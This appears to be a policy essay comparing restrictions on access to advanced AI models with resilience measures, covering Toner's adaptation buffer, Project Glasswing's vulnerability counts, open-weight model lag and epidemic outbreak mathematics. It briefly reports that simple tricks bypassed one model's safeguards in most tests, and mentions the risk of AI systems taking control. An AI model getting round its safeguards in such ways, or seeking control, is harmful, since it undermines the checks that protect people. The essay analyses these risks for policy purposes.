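Kapoor and Narayanan have other objections to relying on a single chokepoint besides the danger of theft. Users might get around a model's safeguards, or an enemy might train a similar model. They add that if only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can use it against every product built on that model. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. On this view, a policy meant to prevent one kind of large-scale harm could make common-cause harm more likely. But Windows became dominant without any government keeping its rivals off the market, and a popular open-weight model could create the same problem.

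Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs more than information to carry out a biological attack. The attacker also has to get materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and defenders can obstruct several of these steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three barriers and each one independently stops nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 9.5%. With only one such barrier, at least one of the 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

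By the same arithmetic, if AI removes one of the three barriers, one attempt in 100 succeeds and the chance of at least one success goes back up to 63%. If a model that supplies the skill also helps with the other steps, it weakens the remaining barriers too. The protection comes from having several barriers, so it makes sense to want one at the AI company, as long as it works, without relying on AI companies alone.

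Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society can live with attacks by computer worms and recover, so it is also surprising that the measures they propose for biology all act before anyone falls ill. They want DNA screening, AI tools that judge how risky new compounds are, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. They don't discuss vaccines, indoor air or hospitals there, which leaves Joy's fear about what happens after a release mostly unanswered.

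### How far enforcement would go

Kapoor and Narayanan object to controls on models partly because of the effort they would take. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent material. Kapoor and Narayanan think widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they expect any government that wants lasting control to keep adding restrictions. It might license each new model, then ban open-weight releases, then limit where researchers can work. They ask supporters of control where they would stop adding restrictions.

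Some of their historical examples don't show this happening, because the government ended up with narrower powers than it first sought. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Court rulings and later presidential decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Their example of dynamite fits better, since the terrorism that followed its invention helped justify more FBI surveillance.

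People who fear a biological attack can also worry about heavy-handed rules. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments will have to impose some binding rules on AI but should act "as surgically as possible", because regulation can destroy economic value or make the original problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider export controls on AI chips a modest measure, and think testing models before release could help defenders prepare.

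Their better argument is that many resilience measures are useful whoever turns out to be right about AI. An early-warning system for engineered epidemics will also detect natural ones. If attackers never use AI to make a weapon, a hospital that has improved its computer security is still harder to hack, whereas a ban on a useful model will have deprived its users of it for no gain. This is a strong reason to build resilience but a weaker one to give up controls, because the two can be used together.

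### Underfunded and largely untested

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while when fast-spreading malware was new, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, because many of them have weak defences.

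Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They say this is because resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and many local organisations to change what they do. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order, and voters may feel that the companies deserve it. They hope that governments will get better at ordinary policymaking. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan was more optimistic about society's preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we’re on track."

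It's hard to see how both can be right. If resilience depends on a kind of government the United States doesn't currently have, relying on it means relying on something nobody has built yet. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that controlling AI models for decades would also require a competent government.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are also cautious, describing current resilience efforts in the *International AI Safety Report* as "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so it isn't the work of people hostile to their view. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little evidence about how well most measures work against AI-related threats. In biosecurity, the report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the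 advantage and that AI may increase it.

One problem is that resilience benefits everyone a little, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in total for projects to protect society's systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million joint fund. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, but the report doesn't specify how much of it will go there.

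An untested measure may still work. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure how well the safeguards on open-weight models would withstand real attackers, so restricting models isn't a proven alternative.

### Surviving the first attack

The strongest objection to resilience is that people learn from early attacks only if they survive them. Software companies improved their products over years of worms and viruses because each attack showed them something to fix. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists other cases in which this sort of learning worked. He writes that new technologies normally go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as American coal mining and meatpacking did. Many miners died in the meantime, but an explosion in one mine could not spread to all the others, whereas a contagious disease might reach most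 of the world before anyone had learned much from it.

Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* but doubts that AI will stay normal, because earlier technologies such as cars and railways couldn't improve themselves. In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he points to cyber and biological risks and to abilities that surprise even a model's developers, and concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. They complain that he doesn't say exactly what he would restrict. Unexpected abilities also make both restriction and resilience harder. A government can't withhold a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed unless it withholds the whole model, but clean air and spare hospital beds help against diseases that nobody predicted.

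Other critics go further. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, attributes the popularity of Kapoor and Narayanan's view mostly to wishful thinking. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against the view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) uses a more helpful example, the economist Tyler Cowen's description in early March 2020 of two groups arguing about COVID-19. One group looked at how fast cases were growing and expected a pandemic. The other thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the world was too hard to model. The AI Futures Project says it was right to act on the best guess available, because certainty might come too late. It is mainly worried about hostile AI systems far more capable than people, but its point about timing applies equally to a human attacker with a contagious disease.

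Kapoor and Narayanan's partial answer is that defenders can learn from exercises in which nobody gets hurt, and that natural epidemics test many of the same defences as deliberate ones. COVID-19 was a terrible early event that most people survived. But people who survive an attack or epidemic don't always take the chance to learn from it. In 2025, five years after COVID-19 began, Kapoor and Narayanan were still repeating the old complaint that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics.

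*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, warns policymakers against "trying to prevent all harm". That is sensible advice about fraud or broken websites, where governments can tolerate some failures while they work out what to do. It is much harder to follow when the first failure might cause most of the harm. But controls on models can also have a first failure, perhaps because someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. If a government has relied on those controls and neglected everything else, hospitals and laboratories will be no better prepared for the first attack than they were before.

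Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, while defenders catch up. But they object to governments trying to keep the restrictions in place permanently.

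## The case for restricting access only long enough to build defences

Controls on access also have to succeed every time, which becomes less likely the longer they must last. If a control has a 10% chance of failing in any given year, it has a 90% chance of lasting one year but only about a 35% chance of lasting ten (0.9^10). Cutting the yearly risk to 1% helps a great deal, but the control still has only about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years (0.99^50).

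The same control is much more likely to succeed if it only has to last six months. Even with a 10% yearly risk of failure, it has about a 95% chance of holding that long. This is the basic reason for using restrictions to delay attackers while defences are built, rather than to keep them out permanently.

An AI company can close a criminal's account, but it can't recall a model's parameters, or weights, once others have copied them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that an open-weight model has "no undo button", and the same is true of a closed model whose weights have leaked.

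### Toner's adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the case for denying access, including the premise that a single attack could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

Her reason is that a policy can have two different targets. One is the best model in the world at any given time, which costs more to train every year. Governments can track it by watching a few enormous data centres. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid or make a dangerous germ. Once one company has reached that level, matching it gets cheaper over time. An attacker needs only that fixed ability, even if better models exist.

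Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

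Restriction can therefore only delay the spread of a given ability. Toner calls this delay the adaptation buffer, and it begins once defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. She says developers and governments can lengthen it by delaying its end, for example by keeping new models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. They can also start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. AI companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known germs.

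One advantage of her approach, which she doesn't dwell on, is that better defences raise the level of ability an attacker needs. If a company repairs every flaw that this year's models can find, next year's attackers will need a better model, and the defenders will have gained a new buffer.

Toner acknowledges that this approach may fail. If AI improves very fast, she writes, several new threats could arrive together within a few years, and in that case she doesn't like our chances. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, or power companies might take too long to change their practices. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that society can adapt to the danger of AI systems themselves taking control, because it has no experience with machines more capable than humans. Controls on the largest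 data centres might help with that danger, since it comes from the most advanced models.

She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and worry about an AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists. If so, they disagree with her less than they appear to.

### How long the delay lasts

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough measure of the delay developers provide without any new law. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private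 models, so a company that tests its own unreleased models can give more warning than the figures suggest.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at 6 to 7 months by comparing the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so their results don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

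Attackers may also want a model they can run at home. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, as of August 2025 models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the leading models within a year, sooner than Toner's couple of years.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, not training one, so it doesn't directly measure how quickly a newcomer could build a dangerous model. But it does mean that an attacker with a small budget can soon make many more attempts, and that defenders can check their own software at the same discount.

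None of these figures measures how far open-weight models lag in biology, so assuming a delay of three to seven months for pandemics is a guess based on other fields.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic tried this approach in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company limited access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first, and called this Project Glasswing. At the start of June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it decided to admit about 150 more. On June 9, nine weeks after the first partners got access, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release, with safeguards that passed some requests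 to a weaker model.

The last count before that release appeared on May 22 in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had repaired. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It reported these figures for serious flaws:

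| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic anticipated the criticism that few of the flaws had been patched, explaining that many of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier still complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

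The later figures are larger but inconsistent. Anthropic told reporters in October that the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). For open-source software, 629 of 5,087 flaws were confirmed repaired as of the end of November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Four weeks earlier, the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger is probably incomplete, since in September it listed 202 repairs when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

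By any of these counts, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only a small share of the known flaws when the buffer ended. The model had made flaws easy to find, but people still had to check each one, write a fix and persuade users to install it. A longer restriction would have helped most if somebody had also paid for more maintainers.

The restriction gave the partners a head start of about five months over attackers using open-weight models, close to what one would expect from the surveys of those models. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced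 cyber capabilities* (2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making these claims, but Lee and Barry also rank GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

Not everyone thinks restricting access was necessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that an open-weight Mythos in April would have caused more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. A run of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which some called Black October. At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead. VulnCheck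 found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This may be because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because they were repaired in time. The count excludes any flaws that attackers could have found with their own copy of the model.

The software industry now has shorter deadlines for repairing flaws. Security researchers have usually given a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, about half of a six-month buffer. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this to 30 days for serious flaws. Even a quick repair protects nobody until users install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs into working attacks on Firefox before the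 update had reached users.

### Buying time against pandemics

The biologist Kevin Esvelt applied a similar idea to pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would have the skill and information to start a new pandemic alone. To delay this, he wanted a treaty against laboratory work that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, legal liability for catastrophic accidents and misuse, and universal screening of DNA orders. He proposed routine genetic sequencing to detect anything spreading exponentially, including a germ nobody had seen before. His defences, which included protective equipment for essential workers and germ-killing lights in buildings, were meant to stop nearly all infections while keeping food, water, power and policing going.

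Esvelt mainly wants to delay the spread of knowledge about viruses, not AI models, so his proposal is closer to Joy's than to Toner's. But Joy urged scientists to give up some kinds of research because he thought defences were hopeless, while Esvelt wants to hold some research back because he thinks defences could work, given time to build them.

In a 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a plan that relies even more on defence. It combines protective masks, cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster development of medicines and vaccines. He particularly likes physical barriers because a germ has to reach someone's body whatever its genes are. Filters can therefore work against a germ that nobody has identified yet, unlike vaccines, which have to match it.

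Both men treat engineered pandemics as among the gravest threats, yet they assume that some attackers will eventually get through and ask how to keep people alive when that happens. If a harm's ability to spread were enough to settle the choice in favour of denying access, they should have put nearly all their effort into denying it.

The main difficulty is having enough time to build the defences. A government can stockpile masks, so a buffer of a year or two could be enough for those. Improving the air in most of a country's buildings would take much longer than the few months that AI companies' current practices provide. Governments would have to begin before a model was clearly dangerous, or find some other way to delay an attack, such as DNA screening.

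### How the layers multiply

A catastrophe requires an attacker to gain access to the capability, carry out an attack that works, and start something that then spreads. Its probability is therefore:

chance of access × chance that the attack works, given access × chance that it spreads, given that it works

Suppose a group has a 20% chance of gaining access and, if it does, a 10% chance of carrying out a successful attack, which then has a 50% chance of spreading widely. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. Halving any one of the three numbers cuts it to 0.5%, and halving all of them cuts it to 0.125%. In this example, a control on access that fails half the time reduces the risk as much as a filter or mask programme that halves the chance of spread.

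The average chance of success given access depends on which groups have access. Suppose 100 groups have access to a dangerous model. Fifty have no chance of success with it, and the other 50 each have a 2% chance. A control that keeps out only the first 50 halves the number of groups with access, but the average chance of success among the remaining groups doubles from 1% to 2%, so the danger is unchanged. This may describe safeguards that stop beginners but that an expert can get round in an afternoon.

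Layers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose that all three layers work in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a political crisis leaves inspectors unpaid, laboratories unguarded and mask stockpiles out of date. Each layer fails one year in ten. Multiplying the three failure rates as if they were independent would give a one in 1,000 chance that all three fail in a given year, but the real chance is one in ten.

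### When denial and mitigation compete

If the two approaches share one budget, they compete to some extent, because improving one reduces the benefit of improving the other. In the example above, an attacker who gains access has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so halving the chance of access from 20% to 10% lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If better defences had already cut that 5% to 0.5%, the same improvement in access controls would lower the risk by only a twentieth of a point. A government should spend each additional sum on whichever approach reduces the risk more for the money. Since the early gains from any measure usually cost less than the later ones, it will probably end up buying some of each.

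Depending on the timing, restricting access and building defences can each make the other more valuable. Suppose a dangerous model will be freely available in six months and the defences will take 18 months to build. People would be exposed for a year. Restricting the model for six more months would halve that period, and so would finishing the defences six months sooner. But if nobody is building defences, the extra restriction only postpones the danger.

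Restricting access can also slow work on defences if it keeps defenders from getting the tools they need. Glasswing partly avoided this by giving defenders the model first, and Anthropic has since set up access tiers for vetted security professionals. The Hacker News describes a test in which the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks, while those in the tier for authorised attack testing blocked none. Vetting works better for a large security company than for a volunteer who maintains an obscure open-source project, though the volunteer may need the help more.

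Restrictions and defences often have different funders. AI companies pay for most safeguards on their own models, while taxpayers pay for hospitals and mask stockpiles, so requiring safeguards doesn't have to reduce spending on stockpiles. DNA screening and disease detection are more likely to compete for the same public biosecurity budget, and all of these measures compete for legislators' attention. A permanent restriction is the most likely to crowd out defences, because the authorities have to watch more people and computers every year as the dangerous ability gets cheaper, while the cost of maintaining a mask stockpile stays about the same.

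## Whether spread is without limit: the mathematics of outbreaks

The case for denying access holds only if nobody can limit the loss once a spreading attack succeeds. In standard epidemic models, this is true of only some outbreaks. It depends on R (the average number of new cases that one case causes), how late the response starts, and whether the response can bring R below 1.

### Outbreaks that die out

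Mathematicians treat the start of an outbreak as a branching process. Each case causes a random number of new cases, perhaps none or perhaps five, with an average of R. Each new case then does the same, independently of the others. If one person brings a disease into a city, there is 1 case in the first round, an average of R in the second, R² in the third, and so on. When R is below 1, these numbers shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

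1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With an R of 0.5, one introduction causes 2 cases on average, including the first. With an R of 0.9 it causes 10, and with an R of 0.99 it causes 100.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Suppose R is 0.9 and everyone is equally infectious, so the number of people each case infects varies only by chance (a Poisson distribution). About 41% of introductions then go no further than the first person, while a little under 2% lead to 100 or more cases. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can also happen with R below 1 if some people are much more infectious than others.

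When R is above 1, the sum has no finite limit, but an outbreak may still end early because the first few people happen to infect nobody. Call the chance of this q. The outbreak dies out only if every branch that starts from the first case dies out, and each branch has the same chance q of doing so. If the first person infects two others, the chance that both branches die out is q², and if that person infects three, it is q³. Averaging over all the numbers of people the first case might infect gives an equation for q. When everyone is equally infectious, the equation is

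q = exp(−R(1 − q))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every outbreak eventually ends. At an R of 3, q is about 6%, and most of that is the 5% chance that the first person infects nobody.

Real diseases often spread much less evenly. In 2005, James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated that a few people caused most of the infections in the SARS outbreaks. They measured this unevenness with a number called k, which is smaller when fewer people cause most of the infections. Their estimate for SARS was 0.16. If R is still 3, a k of 0.16 means that about 62% of infected people pass the disease to nobody, and the chance that an outbreak dies out rises from 6% to 76%. COVID-19 may have spread even less evenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put its k at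 about 0.1, which suggests that roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread.

These figures are less certain than they look, because investigators often lose track of an outbreak. The last people recorded in each chain then appear to have infected nobody, even if they did infect others. When *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* left those people out, its estimates of k rose about tenfold, to 0.87 for SARS. With that k and an R of 3, the chance that an outbreak dies out is only about 36%. Leaving them all out probably overestimates k, since some of them really did infect nobody.

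An attack is less likely than an accident to die out by chance, because an attacker can introduce the pathogen in several places, while a laboratory leak may start with one infected worker. If each of ten independent introductions has a 76% chance of dying out, the chance that at least one takes off is more than 93%. For the same reason, it is hard for defenders to stop every attack.

### How far an epidemic gets

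The branching process assumes there are always new people to infect. The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic accounts for growing immunity, and *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation.

Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. In a city of N people, zN people catch it, and each of them exposes R others on average. That makes RzN exposures in all, or Rz for each resident, though an exposure does nothing to someone who has already had the disease. If the exposures fall on people at random, the chance that a particular resident has none is exp(−Rz). The residents with no exposures are the ones who escape, so the share who catch the disease is

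z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

One can solve this equation by guessing z = 1, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. For an R of 2, the guesses go from 100% to 86%, 82%, 81% and eventually just under 80%.

| R | Share infected if nobody responds | Share of transmission to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

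The right-hand column comes from a simpler calculation. If masks, isolation and other measures block a share b of transmission, R falls to R × (1 − b). The new R is below 1 when b is more than 1 − 1/R. At an R of 3, defenders have to block more than two-thirds of transmission.

At an R of 3, 94% is both the share of people infected and the chance that an outbreak takes off when everyone is equally infectious. The two figures match because the equations are the same if q is replaced by 1 − z. Superspreading changes the chance that an outbreak takes off but not the final size of a large epidemic, which depends on R alone because the differences between its many cases average out.

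The spread therefore has a limit, but a limit of 94% still allows nearly everyone to be infected. The equation, and so the figures in the table, also assume that people mix at random and don't change their behavior during the epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* discusses what happens if people become more careful as the disease gets more common, which makes an early case more likely to infect someone than a late one.

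### Treating the sick or stopping the spread

A measure can reduce the number of cases or the damage from each case. A better drug for patients in intensive care reduces the damage from each case. In *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, the terms for hospital and intensive care affect how many people need beds but do not appear in the formula for the total number infected. If the drug halves the chance of dying, it halves the deaths, whatever the value of R.

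The benefit of reducing spread depends heavily on the starting value of R. Suppose a disease that kills 1% of the people who catch it arrives in a city of a million. The health service can afford either a treatment that halves the death rate or masks that halve R. The table shows the deaths if the outbreak takes off.

| Starting R | No measures | Treatment | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,400 | 4,700 | 5,800 |
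| 1.8 | 7,300 | 3,700 | Fewer than 1 for each introduction |

At a starting R of 3, the treatment saves more lives than masks do, because masks lower R only to 1.5 and 58% of the city still gets infected. At a starting R of 1.8, masks lower it to 0.9. Each introduction then causes about 10 cases on average, and there is one death for every ten introductions.

The masks in effect turn a spreading harm into a bounded one, because the toll now depends on how many people the attacker infects. The third premise of the case for denying access is therefore false for that disease in that city.

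Small changes in R matter most near the threshold of 1. In a city of a million, lowering R from 3 to 2.9 prevents about 7,000 infections, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1 prevents nearly all of the 176,000 otherwise expected. Measures that don't seem worth the money when tested alone can therefore stop an outbreak together. If masks halve an R of 3 and cleaner air halves it again, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would leave R at 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow.

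Lowering R can help even if R stays above 1. In the simplest standard model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of an epidemic with an R of 3, compared with about 6% when R is 1.5. The total number infected falls by less than 40%, but the peak falls by almost 80%, which could decide whether hospitals have enough beds.

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, distinguish several things that governments mean when they say an outbreak is "under control". They can mean that an area has no transmission, that R is below 1, or that severe cases are few enough for the health service to cope. A response that fails by the first two standards may succeed by the third, so the claim that a spreading attack would be uncontrollable is ambiguous unless the standard is stated.

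### The cost of starting late

None of this helps much if nobody notices the outbreak in time. With the three-day doubling time used earlier, one case becomes about a million in 60 days.

A doubling time of three days is realistic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every three days in early 2020, before governments intervened. Most early published estimates ranged from five to seven days. A planner who assumed six days would have expected one case to become 32 in a month, whereas doubling every three days would produce about 1,000.

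Governments also had to wait to find out whether their measures were working. Infected people took about five days to develop symptoms and usually several more to reach hospital, where most testing took place. A new measure typically took at least nine days to affect the figures, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. After the UK told people with symptoms to isolate on March 13, 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days.

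R alone does not show how fast an epidemic grows, because it measures how many new cases each case causes, not how many occur per day. Pellis and colleagues show that an epidemic with an R of 2.2 could double in just over a week or in three and a half days, depending on how soon each person infects the next.

One formula combines the effects of delay and of R. If defenders bring R below 1 and keep it there, each person newly infected at that point leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including their own. The table gives the total from that point on.

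| Newly infected when measures start | If R falls to 0.5 | If R falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 10 million |

If infections are doubling every three days, a three-day delay in responding doubles every total in the table. This has the same effect as the attacker infecting twice as many people at the start. So even when a response works, the size of the harm depends on how quickly the defenders act as well as on what the attacker did.

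Better detection can therefore prevent many infections. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares two simulated epidemics in which a government adjusts its restrictions as cases rise and fall. In one, the case figures come from hospital tests and are 14 days old. In the other, they come from rapid public testing and are two days old. Total cases were 80% lower with the more recent figures, and restrictions were slightly lighter on average.

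Delay can also make it harder to get R below 1. A team that can trace the contacts of 50 patients a day may stop an outbreak of 50 cases a day but not one of 5,000. Thompson and colleagues note that mask wearing and limits on large gatherings depend less on the size of the outbreak, but these are burdensome because they apply to everyone.

Hardening that leaves R above 1 still gives defenders more time. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives a rough formula for how long cases take to double: 0.69 × T/(R − 1), where T is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If T is five days, cases double in about three and a half days at an R of 2 and in about seven days at an R of 1.5. After a month, one case has become about 400 at the higher R and 20 at the lower. Cleaner air that fails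 to stop an outbreak might still keep it much smaller until a health service notices it.

To keep the harm bounded, a response also has to last until the disease dies out or something more lasting, such as a vaccine, replaces it. If a lockdown brings R down to 0.8 but ends while some people are still infectious, R goes back up, and most of the population can still catch the disease. Like Toner's adaptation buffer, restrictions only give people time to prepare a more lasting response. Thompson and colleagues think severe restrictions may be appropriate to keep cases low while scientists develop a vaccine.

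### Diseases that spread before symptoms

The simplest response is to isolate people when they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues worked out when this is enough. They use θ for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never have any. If every patient isolates perfectly as soon as symptoms begin, only that share is left, and R falls to θ × R. Isolation therefore stops the outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R, which means that each person infects, on average, fewer than one other while they have no symptoms.

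The right-hand column below is 1/θ, the highest R that perfect isolation alone could control. The figures for the first three diseases are based on Fraser and colleagues' estimates. For COVID-19, *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* puts θ at 62%, with a range of 50% to 92%. Most official estimates of R in early 2020 were between 2 and 3.

| Disease | Estimated R | θ | Highest R that isolation can control |
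|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Uncertain, at most 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| COVID-19 | 2 to 3 | About 62% | About 1.6 |

SARS and COVID-19 had similar values of R, but isolating the sick could stop only SARS. Pellis and colleagues similarly point out that a disease with an R of 4 that spreads only after symptoms appear is easier to stop than one with an R of 2 that spreads mostly before they appear.

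Assuming perfect isolation is also optimistic. If an influenza has an R of 2 and a θ of 40%, isolating all patients lowers R to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If a quarter of them don't isolate, because they can't afford to miss work or think they have a cold, R is 1.1 and the outbreak grows.

Health services can go further by tracing patients' contacts and quarantining them before they fall ill, or by testing people who feel well. This takes more staff and has to happen quickly. *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing* models a scheme of regular testing and finds a sharp boundary between minor transmission and a major epidemic. In the model, test results could stay valid for only about two weeks without leading to a major epidemic, even if nobody spread the virus before showing symptoms. With a lot of spread before symptoms, people would have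 to test more often and get their results sooner.

### Changing germs, reservoirs and hubs

A response that works at first may stop working because the germ changes. Suppose R is 3, and 80% of people have had a vaccine that blocks all infection. R falls to 0.6. If the vaccine blocks only half of infections with a new variant, R rises to 1.8, even if people are as careful as before. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 partly escaped the protection from vaccines and earlier infections, and governments had to offer booster doses.

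A computer program can change too. If its author has to write each new version, defenders face something closer to a series of separate attacks, because the author must do more work each time the defenders catch up. Defenders don't have that advantage against a program that alters itself.

Some diseases survive in animals after they have disappeared from people. Suppose R among people is 0.8, so that each introduction leads to five cases on average, including the first. If animals infect 20 people a year, there will be about 100 human cases a year for as long as the animals carry the disease. Each outbreak dies out, but isolating patients will never stop new ones from starting. An infected laptop that nobody has switched on for a year can restart a computer outbreak in the same way.

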